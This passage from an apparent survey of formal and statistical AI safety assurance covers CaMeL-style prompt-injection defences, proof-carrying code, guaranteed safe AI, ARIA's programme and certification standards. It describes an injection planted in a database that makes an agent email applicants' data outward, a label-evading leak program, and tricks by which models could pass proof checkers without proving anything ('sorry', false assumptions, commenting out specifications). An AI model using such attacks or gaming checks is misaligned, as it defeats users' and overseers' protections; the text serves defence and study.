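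For more complicated systems, the hard part is finding the recoverable states. The switch can come too late if engineers include too many, while including too few makes the fallback take over unnecessarily and the machine perform worse. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats finding them as the central difficulty in designing a safe switching rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the shield automatically before training. Its demonstrations are small grid worlds, such as one in which an agent must cross slippery ground without falling into lava.

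### Planning before reading

An AI agent's emails and payments also pass through ordinary software. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses this to defend agents against prompt injection.

It builds on an idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a program like this one:

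```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
file    = fetch(title)
send_email(address, file)
```

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so a sentence hidden in the notes can add a step. Here, the program is complete before any model reads the notes, so the hidden sentence can't add a command to delete files, though it may still corrupt the quarantined model's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

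The hidden sentence could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind team with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches labels to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources:

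> sources of f(v₁, …, vₙ) = sources of v₁ ∪ … ∪ sources of vₙ.

The address therefore carries the label of the meeting notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one that allows emails only to recipients the user has named or already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user. The check is ordinary code, so instructions in the notes cannot override it.

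FIDES, a related design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels each value as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. If an agent combines an untrusted public web page with a trusted secret file, the result is untrusted and secret.

### Results with and without CaMeL

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection with 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel agency. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents, in which an orchestrator delegates work to two to four specialists. They ran each model on 949 attacked tasks. Their agents had no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted data.

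| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested. The argument for using CaMeL with a model like GPT-5.5 depends on CaMeL's guarantee against attacks outside the benchmark.

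The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An orchestrator got the data from a database agent and pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. Those instructions included a sentence that an attacker had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated all of its instructions as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system has this weakness if it has at least two agents, at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents that can pass on what their tools return. Some user request will then let the data change an agent's plan.

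The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and labelled data, which are sent separately. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, but never the data.

These designs also make agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the whole plan before it had any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add another lookup when a database query shows that one is necessary, unless the plan already allows for it.

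CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policy checks are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without attacks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. Some tasks require what the policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details are in an untrusted file.

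### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL restricts what an agent does but doesn't ensure that the data it reads is true, so the agent may still repeat a false claim from a web page. CaMeL also trusts the user's message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) objects that attackers can trick users into giving the agent a malicious prompt, and the privileged model will then plan the attack.

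Untrusted data can also determine which of a plan's existing branches runs. This is usually harmless, but it can be a problem when the plan has too many branches. When Garby and colleagues ran a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. With the policy checks off, whoever wrote the file could then use any tool.

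Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. To keep users from approving everything without looking, Tallam and Miller suggest asking for light confirmation when untrusted data affects changes within the user's own files, and reserving full checks for irreversible or outwardly visible actions, such as payments. Secrets can also escape through channels that the labels don't cover. If a plan fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

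The interpreter is itself unproved software. Garby and colleagues found that its labels can miss some flows of information, as in this program:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 10000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, a becomes False and gets a secret label. The next line does nothing, so b stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, b becomes False and no email goes out. The stranger therefore learns whether the balance is above 10,000, even though b never had a secret label. An attacker who can't write the plan would need the privileged model to produce code like this, so the flaw may be hard to exploit. But it means the labels don't guarantee secrecy, and multi-CaMeL has the same problem.

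Garby and colleagues responded by building an interpreter in the proof language Lean and proving a form of noninterference for every program it can run, including programs that a model writes during the run. Roughly, changing a secret doesn't change the probability of anything a public observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. With the same exception, changing an untrusted input doesn't change the probability of any trusted action. They believe theirs is the first such interpreter for AI agents with machine-checked security theorems.

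With its checks on, the Randori agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its score isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's 18. The margins of error are also about 20 percentage points or more because there are only 16 tasks. Randori's planning model can approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance, which weakens the guarantee. Without this option, no attack succeeded in tests with two of the models, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one and from 31 to 26 with the other.

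Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model. When the user has chosen to take the payee from a file, rules about the origin of data can forbid the payment altogether, but they provide no way to check whether the file has been tampered with.

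### Programs that carry their own proofs

Models also write software that people run later, often without an interpreter like CaMeL's around it. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, dealt with the same problem for programs from untrusted strangers:

1. The person who will run the program (the consumer) publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
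3. The consumer's software calculates from the program a formula that must be true, called the verification condition, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the program as often as needed without further safety checks.

The calculation in step 3 works backwards through the instructions. For an instruction that loads a value from memory, the rule is

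The condition before the instruction "load r from address a" is that a is a safe address and that the condition after the instruction holds with r replaced by the contents of a.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The user of a program doesn't need to trust its supplier, because any change to the program or its proof either makes the check fail or leaves the program safe. According to *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the software that users have to trust can be just the safety specification and a small checker, which people can inspect even in machine code.

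Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof establishes that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. This proof is enough to protect the consumer's memory, but it doesn't show that the sum is right, so a routine that always returned 0 would also pass.

### How often models produce verified code

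*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs of correctness. Nine models were given formal specifications in three languages, with more than 2,000 tasks in each. In Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs), software finds much of the proof automatically and the model supplies hints, while in Lean the model has to direct the proof in more detail. The models had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

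| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model | Large-number arithmetic, solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The models could usually write the program but struggled with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean scores were low mainly because the models had trained on proofs about mathematics rather than code. A person writing Lean also sees the state of the proof after every step, while the models saw it at most five times on most tasks.

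On an older test, in which models add the missing proof hints to finished Dafny programs, the best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. The 96% record from that later date counts every program that at least one of several models could verify, so it isn't directly comparable with the 68%.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Harder tests are appearing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs within an existing code base. Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, far fewer than the seL4 kernel has, and longer solutions were more likely to fail.

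### When the proof is valid and the program is wrong

A checker can accept a program that nobody would want. Suppose a specification for finding the largest number in a list a requires only that

> result ≥ a[i] for every position i.

Suppose the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For signed 32-bit integers, a program could ignore the list and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number in that format. A proof that this program meets the specification would be valid. The specification also needs to require that the result appear in the list.

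A precondition can cause a similar problem. If a specification covers only lists with fewer than zero elements, every program satisfies it, because there are no such lists.

Models can also get past the proof checker without proving the required result. Dafny and Verus let programmers assume a statement without proving it, and any conclusion follows from a false assumption. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A model could also replace the required result with the statement "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks by searching the answers for forbidden commands and preventing the models from changing the specification. They also prepared for a model that opened a comment before the specification and closed it afterwards so that the checker would skip it, but no model did this.

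These precautions don't help if the specification is weak from the start. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals, so in roughly a quarter of these successes the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. Some specifications also revealed the algorithm, which made the tasks easier.

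Necula's arrangement already prevents the producer from changing the condition to be proved, because the consumer calculates it and accepts only the program and the proof from the producer. To catch weak specifications, developers can withhold ordinary tests from the model and run them on the verified program. The program that always returns 2,147,483,647 would fail a test on the list 3, 1, 2. Models in the benchmark gave trivial but correct solutions when a Dafny specification was weak, so a suspiciously short program is a reason to reread the specification. People still have to read it themselves, but it is often much shorter than the code.

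Developers can also prove a general property once instead of writing a specification for every program. Necula's memory rules and the theorem about Randori's interpreter both apply to programs that nobody has written yet. People can check the wording of one general rule far more carefully than thousands of separate specifications, but neither the memory rules nor the theorem shows that a program gives the right answer.

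No such proof covers anything beyond the program's modelled interface, where testers found most of the bugs in verified distributed systems. Randori's bank, for example, consists of eleven tools written in the same verified language as the agent. A real bank's server might make a payment, but its reply could get lost. If the agent then tried again, the customer would pay twice, even though each instruction had followed the rules. The developers would have to write down their assumptions about the server and test them. They could also prevent double payments by giving each payment a unique number, if the bank agreed to ignore repeats.

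## Guarantees that rely on a model of the world

Proofs about software alone can't show that a medicine helps a patient or that a power grid keeps running. A guarantee about such effects also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change its surroundings.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that others can check. The paper calls any system with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe".

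In their formal definition, a policy π is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and a model m gives the possible results of each action. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, for example

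> ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.000001.

A toy model of a power grid shows how a verifier can get such a bound. Suppose faults have levels. Each second, the controller lowers a fault by one level with a probability of 90%, and otherwise the fault grows by one level. At level 0 the fault is gone, and at level 7 there is a blackout. To bound the chance of a blackout, the verifier uses a function of the level k:

> B(k) = (1/9)^(7 − k).

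B is never negative and equals 1 at a blackout, so the probability of a blackout is at most B's average value. From level k, the average after one more second is 0.9 × B(k)/9 + 0.1 × 9B(k), which is B(k) again, so the average never rises above its starting value, however long the fault lasts. A fault that starts at level 1 therefore causes a blackout with a probability of at most B(1) = (1/9)⁶, or 1 in 531,441.

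Finding a suitable B is hard for a realistic grid, but checking one is much easier. Researchers can therefore train a neural network to propose the function and use a small, trusted program to check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
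| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised scenarios |
| 4 | Models proved faithful to the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some terms | Automated attacks from outside |
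| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
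| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

They consider only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale strong enough. Red-teaming is at levels 1 to 4. A document like OpenAI's Model Spec, with a language model judging compliance, is a level 2 specification. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

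### Whether proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and argue that provable safety is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. They reason that even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. They think that without a proof, a hostile AGI would very likely find a weakness.

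Their plan involves hardware that runs only programs that have a proof of compliance. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would also require proofs before acting. They expect that these programs generally would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a recorded talk, describes a toy case in which software extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly.

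Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write the 2024 paper, which is more modest. It accepts probability bounds as well as proofs, allows the AI system to remain a black box, and recommends testing alongside verification. It also acknowledges that there may be other ways to obtain quantitative guarantees.

The modest version is easier to defend. If a proof's assumptions are true, the system can't do what the proof rules out. But an attacker can exploit a false assumption, as in the Spectre attack. A system without a proof may also have no weakness that an attacker can reach, but Tegmark and Omohundro are right that people have less reason to be confident in such a system beforehand.

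### What an error in the model does to the bound

Suppose faults in the toy grid actually grow 20% of the time instead of 10%. The same method then gives a bound of (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096, about 130 times the original bound. The original proof is still correct, but it applies only to a grid where faults grow 10% of the time.

There is a general rule for how far a bound can be off. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the model's distribution over outcomes is within a distance d of the real one, then

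> real probability of harm ≤ probability in the model + d.

If the model gives a probability of one in a million and d is 0.001, the bound that holds in the world is 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. Proving a probability of one in a billion instead would hardly lower this bound, because nearly all of it comes from possible error in the model.

Model errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. An agent that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so keeping the risk from model error below 0.1% over the year would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion.

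Someone also has to justify the value of d or ε. Supporting a limit of one in a million by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure, and the proof was meant to make that much testing unnecessary. Engineers can justify the value with fewer trials when they have other reasons to trust the model, such as well-tested physics.

The average error can be misleading too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that planning software tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is right about 999 plans but wrongly rates one dangerous plan as safe and the most profitable. The model is wrong about only 0.1% of the plans, but a planner that maximises profit will choose the dangerous one.

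### Assuming the worst

One remedy is to replace the single prediction with a set of possibilities and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. This also covers Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give reliable probabilities.

For example, a warehouse robot might move at 2 metres per second, check its sensors every half second, and need one second and one metre to stop. Its model assumes only that workers can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The gap between robot and worker can shrink by 2 metres between sensor readings and by another 3 metres while the robot brakes. If the robot brakes whenever it detects someone within 5 metres, it will have stopped before anyone touches it.

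The guarantee fails if a forklift arrives at 5 metres per second, because the gap can then shrink by 9.5 metres. The engineers could make the robot brake at that distance, but it would then hardly move in a busy aisle. A conservative model reduces the risk of error but makes the system less useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. Engineers can also, they write, verify a system for a limited period and require a new check before it continues. In the warehouse, a monitor could stop the robot when it detects anything moving faster than 2 metres per second, but the first forklift to do so might hit the robot before it stops.

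### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million. Its original technical areas were mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications. ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

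In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, wrote that he had stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning part because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and water systems.

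Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, reports that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools instead. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. There are two technical areas:

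- Tooling covers a common mathematical language for models, a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs, ways for people to review the results, and research on who should set the specifications.
- Applications will test the tools on software first and later on systems such as energy networks, supply chains and medical devices.

The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann's plan describes aims, and ARIA doesn't appear to have published a finished demonstration as of October 2026. The best evidence she cites comes from an older programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. That result concerned the vehicles' software security, not whether they would fly safely in all weather.

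ARIA said it changed course because of AI progress and the need for faster results, but the change also makes the modelling problem easier. A firewall's environment consists mainly of messages, and engineers can describe every possible message exactly. Some claims about software are still harder to prove than others. To prove that an agent never triggers an unknown bug on someone else's server, engineers need a model of that server, whereas a model of the firewall and its traffic is enough to prove that the firewall blocks unauthorised traffic.

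### World models that a system learns

When an environment is too complicated to describe by hand, its model has to be learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that check their world models while learning them. In a warehouse, for example, engineers would state the task formally, such as "eventually deliver the package and never collide". The agent would learn a simplified model of the warehouse. A verifier would then check whether the agent meets the specification in that model and how closely the model matches the real warehouse. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier would reject risky changes or have the agent collect more data.

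In an unfamiliar situation, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a short program. Existing verification software would check the program and return any violations for the language model to correct.

Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment. He explains that current estimates of the gap between model and reality are conservative and often assume that the data doesn't change or that the agent has been everywhere. His example is a robot that has trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified, which requires detecting where the model lacks data.

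A learned model may also leave out facts that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues note that some models keep only what helps predict rewards, so they may treat two situations as identical even though an action is safe in only one of them. If developers use the same model to train an agent and to check its safety, one error can affect both the training and the check.

### Biology, society and starting conditions

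Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that adequate world models are possible for the most serious risks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would verify that the risk from making a given DNA sequence stays below a stated bound. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal genome, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection lasts for days or years. The speaker in the recorded talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for such a system to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Society is no easier to model, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

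Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model needs only enough detail for its specification and can include its own uncertainty. This works if the specification is narrow. For example, proving that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires reasoning about string comparison, not human cells. But such a proof doesn't cover new pathogens, and a model that honestly included the uncertainty about them would produce a bound too weak to be useful.

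They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. They are right that every safety method makes assumptions about the world. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true.

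Bridges are a better precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this with approximate models and generous safety margins. However, their design rules work when the designer wants the bridge to stand. An AI searching for a design that satisfies every rule but still collapses might find one.

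*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a deeper worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer available, because current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

Even perfect laws don't help without knowledge of the starting conditions. Scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and needed 1.4 petabytes to store the result. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest inferring the missing facts from data, with cautious allowances for error. Engineers can often avoid the problem for machines by proving a property for every starting state in a range. For example, the grid bound holds for any fault at level 1,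 whatever caused it. Nobody knows how to state a comparably simple range for human bodies.

### Checking the machine itself

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that rival companies or countries could check one another's proofs without needing much trust. A computer can check a proof's logic, but someone still has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defective chip or hidden modification. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

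Tamper-resistant hardware is a partial answer. For example, a device can erase its secret keys when someone opens it, so it can no longer identify itself as genuine. This helps once a trustworthy factory has built the device, but people still have to inspect the factory. Ammann lists the link between a proof and the actual system among the programme's open problems.

### Defining harm and staying useful

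The grid's specification was easy to write because a blackout is a definite event. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in general by comparing the outcome with a chosen default and requiring that a different action would have led to a better outcome. They call this definition a starting point, and people would still have to agree on the default. They also warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

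Their best reply is to apply the requirement to the whole system, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggested. That answers the objection for cars and power grids, but not for advice or persuasion.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also objects that people who build only verified tools can't compete with those who build generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall because developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system, but they have no figures for this. Reuse would lower only that cost, and the overcautious warehouse robot would still lose working time every day. Companies will probably accept such losses first where failures are expensive and regulators already demand evidence, as in aviation.

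### How much AI can help with the modelling

Rising scores on verified programming suggest that AI is already making proofs easier to produce, and it can also draft models and search for cases they miss. A proof checker can reject a false theorem within seconds, but testing a model's claims about how a virus spreads takes experiments, which AI can plan but can't always speed up. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that turning everything an AI has learned into formal code may require AGI, and the guarantees might then come too late. AI is therefore likely to help soonest with software and engineered machines, where tests are quick and people already know most of the rules.

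## Standards, audits and law for learned systems

Aviation regulators demand evidence about an aircraft's software before the aircraft can carry passengers. Engineers usually provide it by following DO-178C, under which every piece of code must trace to a requirement. Nobody can trace the weights of a trained network this way, so regulators and standards bodies have had to decide what evidence to accept instead.

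### Why DO-178C doesn't fit a trained network

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests run. Code that the tests never run either serves no requirement or lacks a test. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A network can pass this code coverage check without doing anything useful. The code that runs it is mostly a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. One test image runs nearly all of that code, so coverage is close to 100% even for a network with random weights.

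### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers who follow it connect each requirement to data and test results rather than to the model's weights.

| Stage | What engineers do | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the job of the learned component | Safety requirements for that component |
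| Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | The limits, and a check by experts or in simulation that they are the right ones |
| Data | Collect data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Separate sets for training, internal tests and verification, with a record of their origin |
| Learning | Train and compare models | A log of the choices made, and internal test results |
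| Verification | Test the chosen model on data its developers never saw | Results for each requirement |
| Deployment | Install the model and test the whole system | Integration tests, and a log of errors and how the system copes with them |

At each stage, the engineers also write an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and this argument becomes part of a safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, they go back to an earlier one. For example, poor results on pictures taken at night may mean they need more data, or that the car shouldn't drive itself at night.

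### Verifying a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its computer takes half a second to react, during which the car covers 7 metres, and braking takes another 16 metres. The detector therefore has to find a pedestrian at least 23 metres away. If the pedestrian first becomes visible to the camera at 40 metres and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector has about 12 pictures in which to find the pedestrian in time.

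A pedestrian detector's misses in successive pictures aren't independent, because a pedestrian in a dark coat is hard to see in all of them. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in single pictures will therefore miss the same pedestrian 12 times in a row more often than once in a trillion encounters, the rate if misses were independent. Engineers should set the limit on whole encounters, for instance at most one missed pedestrian in 1,000.

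They also have to decide which conditions the tests must cover. *Verification of the learned model*, part of a guide from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the same university, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario. If the scenarios cover day and night, dry and wet conditions, and pedestrians who are walking, standing or using a wheelchair, there are 12 combinations. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 encounters without a miss support the limit for one combination with 95% confidence, so all 12 need 36,000. Even then, there could be a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 bounds is too low. Correcting for this takes about 5,500 encounters per combination, or 66,000 in all. A random sample of traffic would contain very few wheelchair users on wet nights, so the team would have to seek them out or stage the encounters.

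The guide requires test data that doesn't overlap with the training data. Consecutive pictures from one video are almost identical, so the engineers should split the data by street and day, not by picture. They can use a simulator for rare cases if they have evidence that its pedestrians resemble real ones. The guide also accepts static analysis of the model, such as the robustness proofs described earlier. Those proofs cover small changes to a picture, but they can't detect gaps in the data, such as a lack of pictures of wheelchairs.

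### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has a similar process called learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, in which they refine requirements down to code and then test their way back up. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

1. Define the conditions in which the network will operate, and derive requirements for the network and its data.
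2. Collect and label data, and check that it covers those conditions.
3. Train the network and check it on separate data.
4. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and check it again.
5. Independently confirm that the data and the training met their requirements, then test the whole system.

Step 4 is necessary because the conversion can change the network's outputs, for instance by rounding its weights to fit a smaller processor. EASA's guidance also calls for quantified guarantees of how well the network will perform on new data. These guarantees are statistical bounds that hold only if conditions in flight resemble the data used to derive them.

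In November 2025 EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal turns earlier guidance into detailed specifications, but it isn't binding until EASA adopts it. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began work on a companion industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in 2019 and were still drafting it when EASA made its proposal. They planned to limit the first edition to networks that stop learning before they enter service.

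### Behaviour and procedure

Evidence about behaviour, such as test results or proofs, concerns what a system does, while evidence about procedure, such as risk assessments and records, concerns what its developers did.

| Standard or law | Evidence required | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements, data checks, test results and a safety argument | Both | December 2024 |
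| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | A safety case with an independent assessment, and measurements from the road | Both | Third edition, March 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits | Procedure | December 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data governance, logs, human oversight, and tests of accuracy, robustness and security | Mostly procedure, with some behaviour | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
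| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | For the most capable models, evaluations, attacks on the model, risk reports and incident reports | Both | Code from July 2025; legal duties since 2 August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 | Audits | Depends on what the auditor examines | 2025–26 legislative sessions |

In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. Most providers of high-risk systems in uses such as hiring may assess their own compliance, and they choose their own measures of accuracy. The code of practice is a voluntary means of meeting mandatory duties. As introduced, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

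None of these documents sets a pass mark for a pedestrian detector, but ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require engineers to set one and defend it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, much as BSIMM covers how a company manages software security, so a certified company could still sell a detector that misses wheelchairs. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns that an auditor who can't examine an AI system may be able to vouch only for the provider's internal controls, while the public expects assurance that the system is safe.

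### A claims-based framework for military AI

One way to connect the two kinds of evidence is to start from the claim they are meant to support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for the US Department of Defense, where separate offices review performance, safety, security and legal compliance. In the paper's example, security testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot, while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though neither has considered whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make it move dangerously.

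Under the framework, every system has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The work has three phases:

- To prepare, developers describe the system and its foreseeable misuse, divide the claim into smaller ones, and agree on what evidence each needs and who will judge it.
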